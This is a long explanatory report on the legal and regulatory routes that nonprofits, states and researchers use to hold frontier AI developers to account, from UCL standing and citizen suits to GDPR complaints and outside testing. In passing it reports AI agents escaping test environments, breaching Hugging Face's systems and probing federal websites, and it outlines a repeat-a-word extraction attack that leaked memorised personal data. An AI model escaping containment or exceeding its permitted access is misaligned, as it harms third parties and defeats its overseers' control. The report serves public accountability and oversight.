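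A year later the US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in the mifepristone case. The two rulings are compatible, because one interprets a Californian statute and the other the federal Constitution. But the phrase "injury in fact" in Proposition 64 comes from federal law, so the AI companies will probably argue that California courts should now read it more narrowly too. The trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the 2023 decision unless the California Supreme Court revises it.

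### Where the California suit could fail

The nonprofits say the threat from the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They will have to prove this with records such as timesheets, and the hours must be tied to the practice they are challenging.

Suppose a charity that has taught schools about computer security for ten years learns that a developer's agents are breaking into school networks. Its staff drop other work for 100 hours to write a guide for schools, then spend 60 hours gathering evidence for the charity's lawyers. If an hour of staff time is worth $40, the $4,000 spent on the guide counts towards standing, but the $2,400 spent gathering evidence does not. An appeals court refused to grant standing on the basis of costs like the $2,400 in Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service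 (2015), which Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* lists alongside the Aetna decision.

Under the UCL, the practice being challenged must have caused the plaintiff's loss. The charity's $4,000 loss would support a claim about systems that hack computers, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about superintelligence. The four nonprofits may therefore have standing to challenge some of the five practices but not others. A present loss is hardest to show for the practices that worry them most, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. A group that has spent years explaining those dangers to the public would be in a better position to sue over them than one that mostly helps parents with chatbots.

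Even with standing, the nonprofits must show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. The hacking claim looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and OpenAI has acknowledged the July breach. But computer-crime laws generally apply to people who act knowingly, and OpenAI can argue that it never meant its agents to leave the test.

For the other practices, the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, the doctrine Hunt also used. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Governments have had mixed results with it in California. Ten cities and counties won a case against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A trial judge rejected similar claims against the makers and distributors of opioid painkillers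 in People v. Purdue Pharma. Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law* explains that the prosecutors could not prove any particular marketing statement false or deceptive, and that state law recognised the drugs' medical value. Frontier models are closer to opioids than to lead paint in this respect, since many people use them for ordinary and lawful purposes.

The word "unfair" gives a judge more discretion, because a company that predicts a catastrophe and carries on may seem unfair even if it breaks no other law. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. Engineers and doctors cannot predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty, yet society manages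 those risks. The comparison also helps the nonprofits, because a regulator must approve a new airliner or medicine before the manufacturer can sell it, and American law requires no such approval for frontier models.

The order's breadth may be the hardest part to defend. The statute, as printed by Justia, lets a court issue orders "necessary to prevent" unfair competition. An order to test agents only on isolated computers might prevent another breach like the one in July. A ban on every better model goes much further, since it would cover a model that had improved only at translation. It would also need a definition of "more capable". If a new model writes better code than the old one but worse essays, or does the same work at a third of the cost, the company must be able to tell whether releasing it would be contempt of court.

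The order would bind five groups but not the Chinese developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind and could carry on. The nonprofits could answer that followers learn from the leaders' models, so a freeze would slow them too. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much it would slow them.

California's courts can also decline to apply the UCL when a case would require them to run an industry. In Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare (2001), an appeals court refused to rule on how a health insurer shared financial risk with a group of doctors, because that was a question of complex economic policy. The AI companies could argue that the pace of AI research is the same kind of question. They could add that the White House is already dealing with it, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord there in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks. But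 EconoTimes notes that the accord has no compulsory timetable or sanction.

The companies may also try to move the case to federal court, which is called removal. Hunt reached federal court because the parties had different home states. That ground does not normally allow removal when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and four of these five groups have their headquarters in California. So the companies would have to show that the claims depend on federal law, for example because the nonprofits rely on the federal computer-crime statute.

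Even a successful removal might not help the companies much. The federal standing test would then apply, and the nonprofits would probably fail it. But a federal court that finds no standing in a removed case normally has to return it to the state court, not dismiss it. Removal would therefore delay the nonprofits' case by months without ending it.

Delay alone could defeat these lawsuits. The California Medical Association filed its suit in July 2012, and the ruling on its standing came eleven years later. That ruling only gave it the right to have a trial court examine its evidence. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction much sooner, but only to plaintiffs who show that they are likely to win, and doubts about whether the challenged conduct is unlawful make that difficult.

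Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed a response in court by 13 November, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Florida and eight other states have asked courts for partly similar orders against OpenAI, and their attorneys general need not prove a financial loss.

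### Families who sue after a death

Standing is seldom a problem for a parent who seeks compensation for a child's death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, in federal court, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* describes her allegation that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised exchanges and prompted him to kill himself.

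A nonprofit cannot bring a claim like Garcia's in its own name, but it can provide lawyers, find expert witnesses and explain the case to journalists and legislators. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that specialises in such cases, worked on Garcia's suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm.

Garcia's main claims treated the app as a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, and the family does not have to show that the company broke any regulation. The defendants replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat those words as protected speech at that stage and let most of the case continue, including claims against Google.

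In January 2026, before a jury had heard Garcia's case, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The settlement covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and its terms were not immediately available (ABC 17 News). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement sets no precedent, so Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view. The public also lost the chance to see the companies' internal documents at a trial.

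A campaign cannot prevent a plaintiff from settling. The lawyers' duty is to their client, even if a nonprofit employs them, and a bereaved parent may reasonably prefer money and privacy to years of litigation.

Matthew and Maria Raine, the parents of Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They too allege a defective product, as well as negligence and a breach of the UCL. They claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. They also claim that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it before a rival Google product. Besides damages, they asked for an order requiring age checks, parental controls, refusals that users could not bypass, and regular audits by an independent monitor.

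In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The case had not come to trial by the end of that year.

Both companies changed their products without a court order. The week Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including a pop-up message that directs users who mention self-harm to a helpline. About a year later, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month, and later began estimating users' ages to give minors a more restricted service.

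The timing is good evidence that the lawsuits prompted the first announcements. The later changes had several causes. By the autumn of 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from both companies, and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The lawsuits probably contributed to this pressure. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified before the Senate, and their complaints had already described in detail what happened.

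These families could point to a victim, a date and a written conversation, and each could name product features that might have saved their child. The companies could add those features at modest cost. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic has no such record to show a court, and the changes that followed the two suits would not help stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. Companies may also shift effort towards dangers that people can sue over and away from rarer and larger ones.

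The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. The Raines allege that testing was hurried, and that decision would matter just as much if the new model had been dangerously good at hacking. Before a trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, which can show how a company weighs safety against speed in general. Victims of escaped agents could sue too. Hugging Face has a much better claim to standing over the July breach than any nonprofit, although a company that works with AI developers every day may not want to sue one.

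Injured people can also ask courts for orders about future conduct. On 1 December 2026, parents and students filed a class action against Google in a federal court in Texas, alleging psychological, educational, economic and privacy harms. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) says they want the court to order Google to disable the AI features in its education products. Past harm may not be enough for such an order, as in the Lyons case. But if students have to use whatever software their school provides, they are in a stronger position than the users in Thele v. Google, who could switch Gemini off. This is presumably why the plaintiffs stress that the features are compulsory.

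### Statutes that let citizens sue

In several environmental laws, Congress let private people and groups sue polluters. It created these "citizen suits" because agencies have limited resources and the polluter is sometimes the government. Anyone who wants to sue must first notify the government, which can stop the suit by properly pursuing the violation itself. Otherwise, the court can order the polluter to comply and can impose fines, which go to the US Treasury. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, reports that such suits have won millions from oil and gas operations and ensured the removal of lead pipes in Flint, Michigan.

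A citizen suit in a federal court needs a plaintiff with an injury in fact, but the statute that authorizes the suit makes the rest of the case much easier. In Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000), a company had repeatedly released more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. The Supreme Court held that local people who avoided the river because they reasonably feared the pollution had standing. They did not have to prove that the mercury had damaged the river, and the judge did not have to decide how much mercury was too much, because the permit already set a limit.

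The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has used this kind of suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It alleges that xAI powered a data centre with dozens of gas turbines near Memphis without first getting permits for them, and it wants them shut off until the company complies with the law. The suit concerns air pollution rather than the capabilities of xAI's models, but it could still affect the models by cutting the electricity available to train them.

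In 2026 xAI joined a wider attack on citizen suits. The challengers argue that the Constitution gives the president and federal agencies the power to decide whether and how to enforce federal law, so Congress had no right to give that power to private people. Phillis counted four pending federal cases that August. In one of them, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, is defending the small town of Springfield, Tennessee, against Tennessee Riverkeeper's claim that the town's sewage plant polluted a creek. Riverkeeper had filed thirty earlier suits under the same law since 2010. The foundation sees this as part of the problem because voters can't hold a private group to account for its choice of targets, as they can a government.

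The Trump administration intervened on xAI's side, arguing that cutting off power to AI that supports the Department of War would harm national security, and that the NAACP should not be able to continue the case if the government wants it dismissed. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, replied that this would give the government an unreviewable veto over citizen suits. Many legal experts doubt the constitutional argument, because private people have enforced public laws throughout American history. But David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Phillis it was "not implausible" that the argument would succeed before the current Supreme Court, though he would once have put the chance close to zero.

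A citizen suit for frontier models would need a duty that is as easy to check as the mercury limit. A judge can do little with a duty to "develop AI safely" except argue about what it means. A judge could check whether a company published the results of an outside test before release, followed its own published safety framework, or reported an agent's escape within 72 hours. The law would also have to say who may sue, how much notice they must give, whether the court can halt a release or only impose a fine, and who pays the lawyers. Groups without much money can bring cases if the losing company pays their legal fees.

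The injury requirement would remain a problem in federal court, because few people could show that a missing safety test had already harmed them. Congress could partly solve this by giving the public a right to information. In the Akins case, the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get records that they believed the law required a political group to disclose. An AI law could similarly entitle people to see safety test results, and researchers who were refused them would have an injury of their own. Later cases suggest that the researchers would also need to show how the refusal affected them, for instance by preventing them from completing a study. A successful suit would get them the results but would not stop the model's release.

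Congress could instead copy the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the court awards. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such people have standing even though the fraud did not injure them, because the government has in effect given them part of its own claim. These suits also face a constitutional challenge, and a federal judge in Florida ruled against them in 2024.

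State legislatures have more freedom than Congress to let people sue without showing that they were harmed. Article III does not apply in state courts, and an argument about the president's powers does not apply to private people who enforce a state's own law. One model is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue over a missing warning after giving 60 days' notice, even if they have not been harmed, and keeps a quarter of the penalty. By contrast, California's 2025 law on frontier AI leaves it to the attorney general to enforce developers' safety duties.

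Some law firms have made a business of finding missing Proposition 65 warnings, and many companies now put warnings on almost everything to avoid being sued, so people ignore them. An AI law with the same reward could fill the courts with claims about late paperwork rather than the quality of the tests. Legislators could remove the reward and let citizens ask only for an order to comply. Fewer people would then sue for profit, but enforcement would depend on nonprofits that could afford to bring cases.

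## Complaints to authorities that have powers of their own

A group that cannot sue a developer can take its evidence to a public authority that can act. The authority does not need to have been harmed itself, because legislators have given it the job of enforcing certain laws for everybody. But the group loses control of the matter. Officials choose which complaints to pursue, may care about a different danger than the group does, and can settle without consulting it.

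| Authority | Who may complain | Must it respond? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state attorney general | Anyone | No | Sue for court orders and penalties; supervise charities |
| Data protection authority in the EU | A person whose data the company uses, or a nonprofit acting for that person | Yes | Order changes, ban the use of data, fine up to 4 per cent of worldwide sales or €20 million, whichever is higher |
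| European Commission, on general-purpose models | Companies that build on the model; a scientific panel can send alerts | It need not open a case | Test the model, restrict or withdraw it, fine the provider |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | No | Demand information, seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices |
| OECD National Contact Point | Anyone with a legitimate interest in the matter | Yes | Offer mediation, publish recommendations |

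### The restructuring of OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would keep a stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

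A charity has no owners who could object to such a plan, so state law makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for checking that a charity's assets still serve its purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say. California's attorney general can also authorise someone else to sue over a charity's assets, but can refuse to do so.

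The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) shows that even a large donor was in a weak position. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, asked the judge to block the conversion. She refused because it was a "toss-up" whether his emails with the other founders had created a charitable trust.

The attorneys general also had financial leverage. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised OpenAI $40 billion, and half of it depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A long court fight with either state could therefore have put $20 billion at risk.

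Public Citizen began writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024 about whether OpenAI still behaved like a charity. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and law professors, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

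On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. Ten days later, however, the company told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

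The official scrutiny began before the petitions of 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review more than a year before completing it in October 2025, so she was already at work when OpenAI published its plan. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. Her aims, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, were to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair deal.

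The campaign more plausibly affected what the officials asked for. Attorneys general have often let nonprofit hospitals and health insurers become for-profit businesses as long as a charity received a fair price, and OpenAI's first plan fit that pattern. The campaigners insisted that the public needed control of the company and that money could not replace it. Jennings wanted that too, so the outcome alone cannot show who persuaded whom. But OpenAI had little reason to credit civic leaders if they had made no difference, except perhaps to avoid saying that two attorneys general had forced the change.

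### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which Bonta agreed not to object. When deciding safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when the risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control, and pay for any experts the office hires to examine the change. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter.

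These terms are stronger than a voluntary commitment because Bonta can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco if it breaks them. The petitioners are not parties to the agreement and so cannot sue to enforce it. If they find a breach, they have to persuade the attorney general again.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no control beyond a minority shareholder's vote and a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion. The nonprofit ended up with 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, as well as its powers over safety.

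They also listed what they had failed to get. OpenAI dropped its promise that the nonprofit would make all decisions about artificial general intelligence, its term for systems that outperform people at most valuable work. It also removed the cap on investors' profits, which would have sent any enormous gains to the nonprofit. The rule that the mission comes first does not explicitly cover lobbying or other commercial decisions. Shareholders can dismiss directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

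The most serious weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards. At first the chair of the safety committee was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, and OpenAI has to add just one more such director within a year. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that OpenAI had a series of scandals even under the old structure, when the nonprofit's control was formally stronger.

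Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about a warrant that will give the nonprofit more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee that can stop a release therefore belongs to an organisation that would gain a great deal from rapid growth. The committee's power still has value, but how much depends on whether directors are willing to use it and whether officials notice when they don't.

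### Florida's suit and the pause in training

Attorneys general can also enforce consumer protection law without waiting for a petition. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. His reasons included harm to children and a mass shooting at Florida State University (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). State prosecutors then read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and began a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General.

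On 1 June Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Florida state court. Unlike Hunt, he could sue without having been injured himself, as long as his office determined that the case served the public interest. His office still has to prove its claims, including that OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance.

The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $10 billion if the court treated each of a million users as a separate violation, but $10,000 if it treated an advertising campaign as one violation.

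Florida's lawyers had also prepared for a move to federal court. They based every claim on state law and cited the federal law on children's online privacy only as a standard of fair conduct. The case went to federal court anyway, and in September the judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The nonprofits that are suing five developers in California may want to make the same argument.

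On 28 September, after OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents with its agents, Florida asked for a limit on new models, which it had not done in June. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the state's motion for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The state's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for restraint, writing that "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

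The request to keep minors off ChatGPT falls within the ordinary scope of consumer law because it concerns a product sold in Florida. The request about new models is harder to justify, because OpenAI trains its models elsewhere and an unreleased model has no customers in Florida to deceive. To grant it, a judge would have to connect the training to some harm to Floridians, perhaps by citing agents that had escaped during tests and attacked other people's computers.

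OpenAI had already stopped training its most advanced models when Florida filed the motion. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It had halted development once before, in July, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

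On the day of Florida's motion, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company attributed the delay to concerns among its own researchers. Its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

The motion of 28 September came three days after the pause, so it cannot have caused it, and there is no good reason to think that it caused the delay either. Florida's June lawsuit may have added to the pressure, along with lawmakers, experts and bad publicity. An injunction would still have given the public a new protection, because OpenAI's promise to resume training only when it was confident in its safeguards left OpenAI to decide when that was.

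### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

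Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, but the Meta litigation shows how much attorneys general can win together. The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state that included stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

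OpenAI answered both Florida and the eight states by pointing to its existing protections or safety work and calling for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". This is partly a way of deflecting a lawsuit, but an order against OpenAI would indeed not bind its rivals.

Civil society played a different part in the state suits than in the restructuring. Uthmeier cited a shooting and harm to children as his reasons for investigating, and EPIC, the privacy group that published *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, endorsed his suit only after he had filed it. Nonprofits supplied some of the evidence. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes a line from the motion in which a researcher reacts to a test with the words "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The researcher was the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a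 nonprofit whose staff had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, diets and self-harm. The centre published the results in August 2025, and Florida put them before a judge a year later.

### Data protection complaints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives complainants much firmer rights. People can complain to a national authority if they believe a company is misusing information about them, and can ask a nonprofit to do it for them. They do not need to have lost money. The authority must investigate with due care and report on its progress within three months, and the complainant can take the authority to court if it fails to. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or an order.

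The most active group is noyb, an Austrian nonprofit founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which is difficult when a model produces likely text instead of looking facts up. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish authority received it in September 2024 and was still working on it the following March.

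By then noyb had filed a second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, in a story that correctly gave his home town and number of children. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, which stopped it from repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company in the hope that Norway would keep the case.

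Complaints against Meta had a faster effect. In June 2024 noyb complained in eleven countries about Meta's plan to train AI on the public posts of its European users. Eight days later Meta postponed the plan at the Irish authority's request. The authority was already discussing the plan with Meta, so the complaints were not the only reason for the delay, but filing eleven at once made it harder to let the plan through quietly. Meta began the training in May 2025, after a German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

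Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got the most dramatic result, though no campaign had prompted it to act. In March 2023, after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and a question about the user's age.

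The later penalties had less effect. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period in question. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had changed its product long before any judge looked at the case, because it wanted to return to the Italian market.

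In January 2025 the consumer group Euroconsumers complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. The Garante questioned the company, which replied that European law did not apply to it. Two days after sending its questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. This is about as quickly as any authority has acted on a complaint about a language model. But DeepSeek had also released its model's weights, and the order did not affect copies that people were running on their own computers.

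The law also covers only some of the dangers. It helps when a model defames someone or a company trains on people's private messages, but it may not help when a model can be used to design a weapon, because that need not involve misusing anyone's personal data.

### Complaints and alerts under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does cover such dangers, but a charity cannot formally complain that a model provider has broken its duties, so it needs an ally who can. One possibility is a company that has built a product on the model. The company's complaint must identify the provider, describe the facts and explain which duty the provider has broken. A charity could supply most of this, but finding a company willing to sign the complaint is difficult, because a small firm whose product depends on a developer's model has a lot to lose from a quarrel with that developer.

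The other possibility is the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the most advanced class, whose providers have extra duties, but the Commission has not yet put it there. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts.

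An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to. The Commission can demand documents, have experts test the model, and order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If it decides to do nothing, an outside group would find it very hard to challenge that decision, because the Court of Justice strictly limits challenges by people whom an EU measure does not affect individually.

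Academics have an advantage here that they lack in court, because a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw can report it to the panel's members or even serve on the panel. The words "concrete" and "identifiable" favour findings that others can reproduce. A university team that showed a particular model breaking out of a standard test environment in 30 of 100 attempts would have a good basis for an alert. A general argument that superintelligence would be dangerous probably would not be enough, even if correct.

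### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. Anyone may send it a complaint, but it does not have to give the sender a decision. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so a group may never learn whether its complaint had any effect.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop it from releasing further commercial versions of GPT. That July, newspapers reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information on false statements about real people and on its data security. The center had raised some of the same subjects, but the FTC did not stop any release, which had been the center's main request.

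A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained in June 2025 about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The complaint could have prompted the order, but so could two events in August, when Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The FTC also used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and such a study may lead only to a report.

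When the FTC does bring a case, it can have a company's algorithms deleted, a remedy that few other authorities have used. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms built from customers' photos without proper consent. Losing a model would hurt a frontier developer far more than most fines, but deletion would also be far harder to justify, since one customer's data is a tiny part of what goes into such a model.

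The FTC's priorities change with the administration. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, to stop offering that service. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. A group that expects little from the FTC can send the same complaint to the fifty state attorneys general. The Consumer Federation of America's coalition wrote to both the FTC and the states.

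### The OECD's National Contact Points

These authorities are of little use to people in countries without strong laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a procedure that can be used across borders. About fifty governments have adopted its guidelines on responsible business conduct, which ask multinational companies to respect human rights and to look for harm that their activities might cause. A 2023 revision of the guidelines extended their advice on technology. Each government that has adopted them must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints.

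A trade union, a charity or an affected person can complain. They must explain their interest, give some evidence and connect the harm to the company's activities, but they do not need legal standing. If the harm happened in a country that has not adopted the guidelines, the complaint goes to the contact point in the company's home country. A charity in Nairobi could therefore complain to the American contact point about OpenAI. It could not complain this way about a Chinese developer's activities in Kenya, because neither China nor Kenya has adopted the guidelines.

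The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the contact point offers to mediate, but the company can refuse. At the end, the contact point publishes a statement, which in some countries includes a finding on whether the company followed the guidelines. It cannot fine the company, order it to do anything or make it hand over documents. A few governments add a penalty. Canada, for example, can withdraw its trade support from a company that will not take part.

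No complaint about a frontier language model seems to have reached a published final statement. In the closest well-known case, Privacy International and other groups complained in Britain that the company Gamma had sold spyware that Bahrain used against activists. Two years later, in 2015, the British contact point found that Gamma had not met the guidelines' human rights standards. It recommended that Gamma improve its checks on customers, but Gamma was free to ignore the recommendation.

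## Outside testing and public scorecards

Regulators, courts and journalists need evidence about how a model behaves, and the company that built it holds most of that evidence. Academics and nonprofits therefore run their own tests. How much they can learn depends on how much access the company gives them, and deeper access usually comes with conditions on what they may publish.

| Level of access | What outsiders can find | Who must agree | Who can hold back the results |
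|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Harmful or false answers, weak filters, leaked data | Nobody, though the terms of use apply | Nobody in advance, but the company can close the account |
| Research access | Why a model behaves as it does, and how training changes it | The company, unless the weights are open | Depends on the agreement |
| Testing before release | Dangerous abilities or deception in a nearly finished model | The company | The company, if the agreement allows it |
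| Embedded assessment | How the company trains, monitors and uses models internally | The company, which may also approve the staff | The company can usually require redactions |

### Testing with an ordinary account

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues, from several universities and Google DeepMind, asked ChatGPT to repeat a word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped and printed passages it had memorised in training, including strangers' contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 such passages for about $200. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later began to answer such requests with a warning about the terms of use.

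Anyone with an account can do this kind of testing, and the company has no say in whether they publish. Staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate needed only accounts when they posed as 13-year-olds. But an ordinary user cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, and the company may change either the next day. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

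### Protection for good-faith testers

Testers often have to break the terms of use, because the simplest way to find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon is to ask it. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules such as reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for the research, or would at least give them a fair appeal. More than 100 researchers and other experts supported the idea in an open letter.

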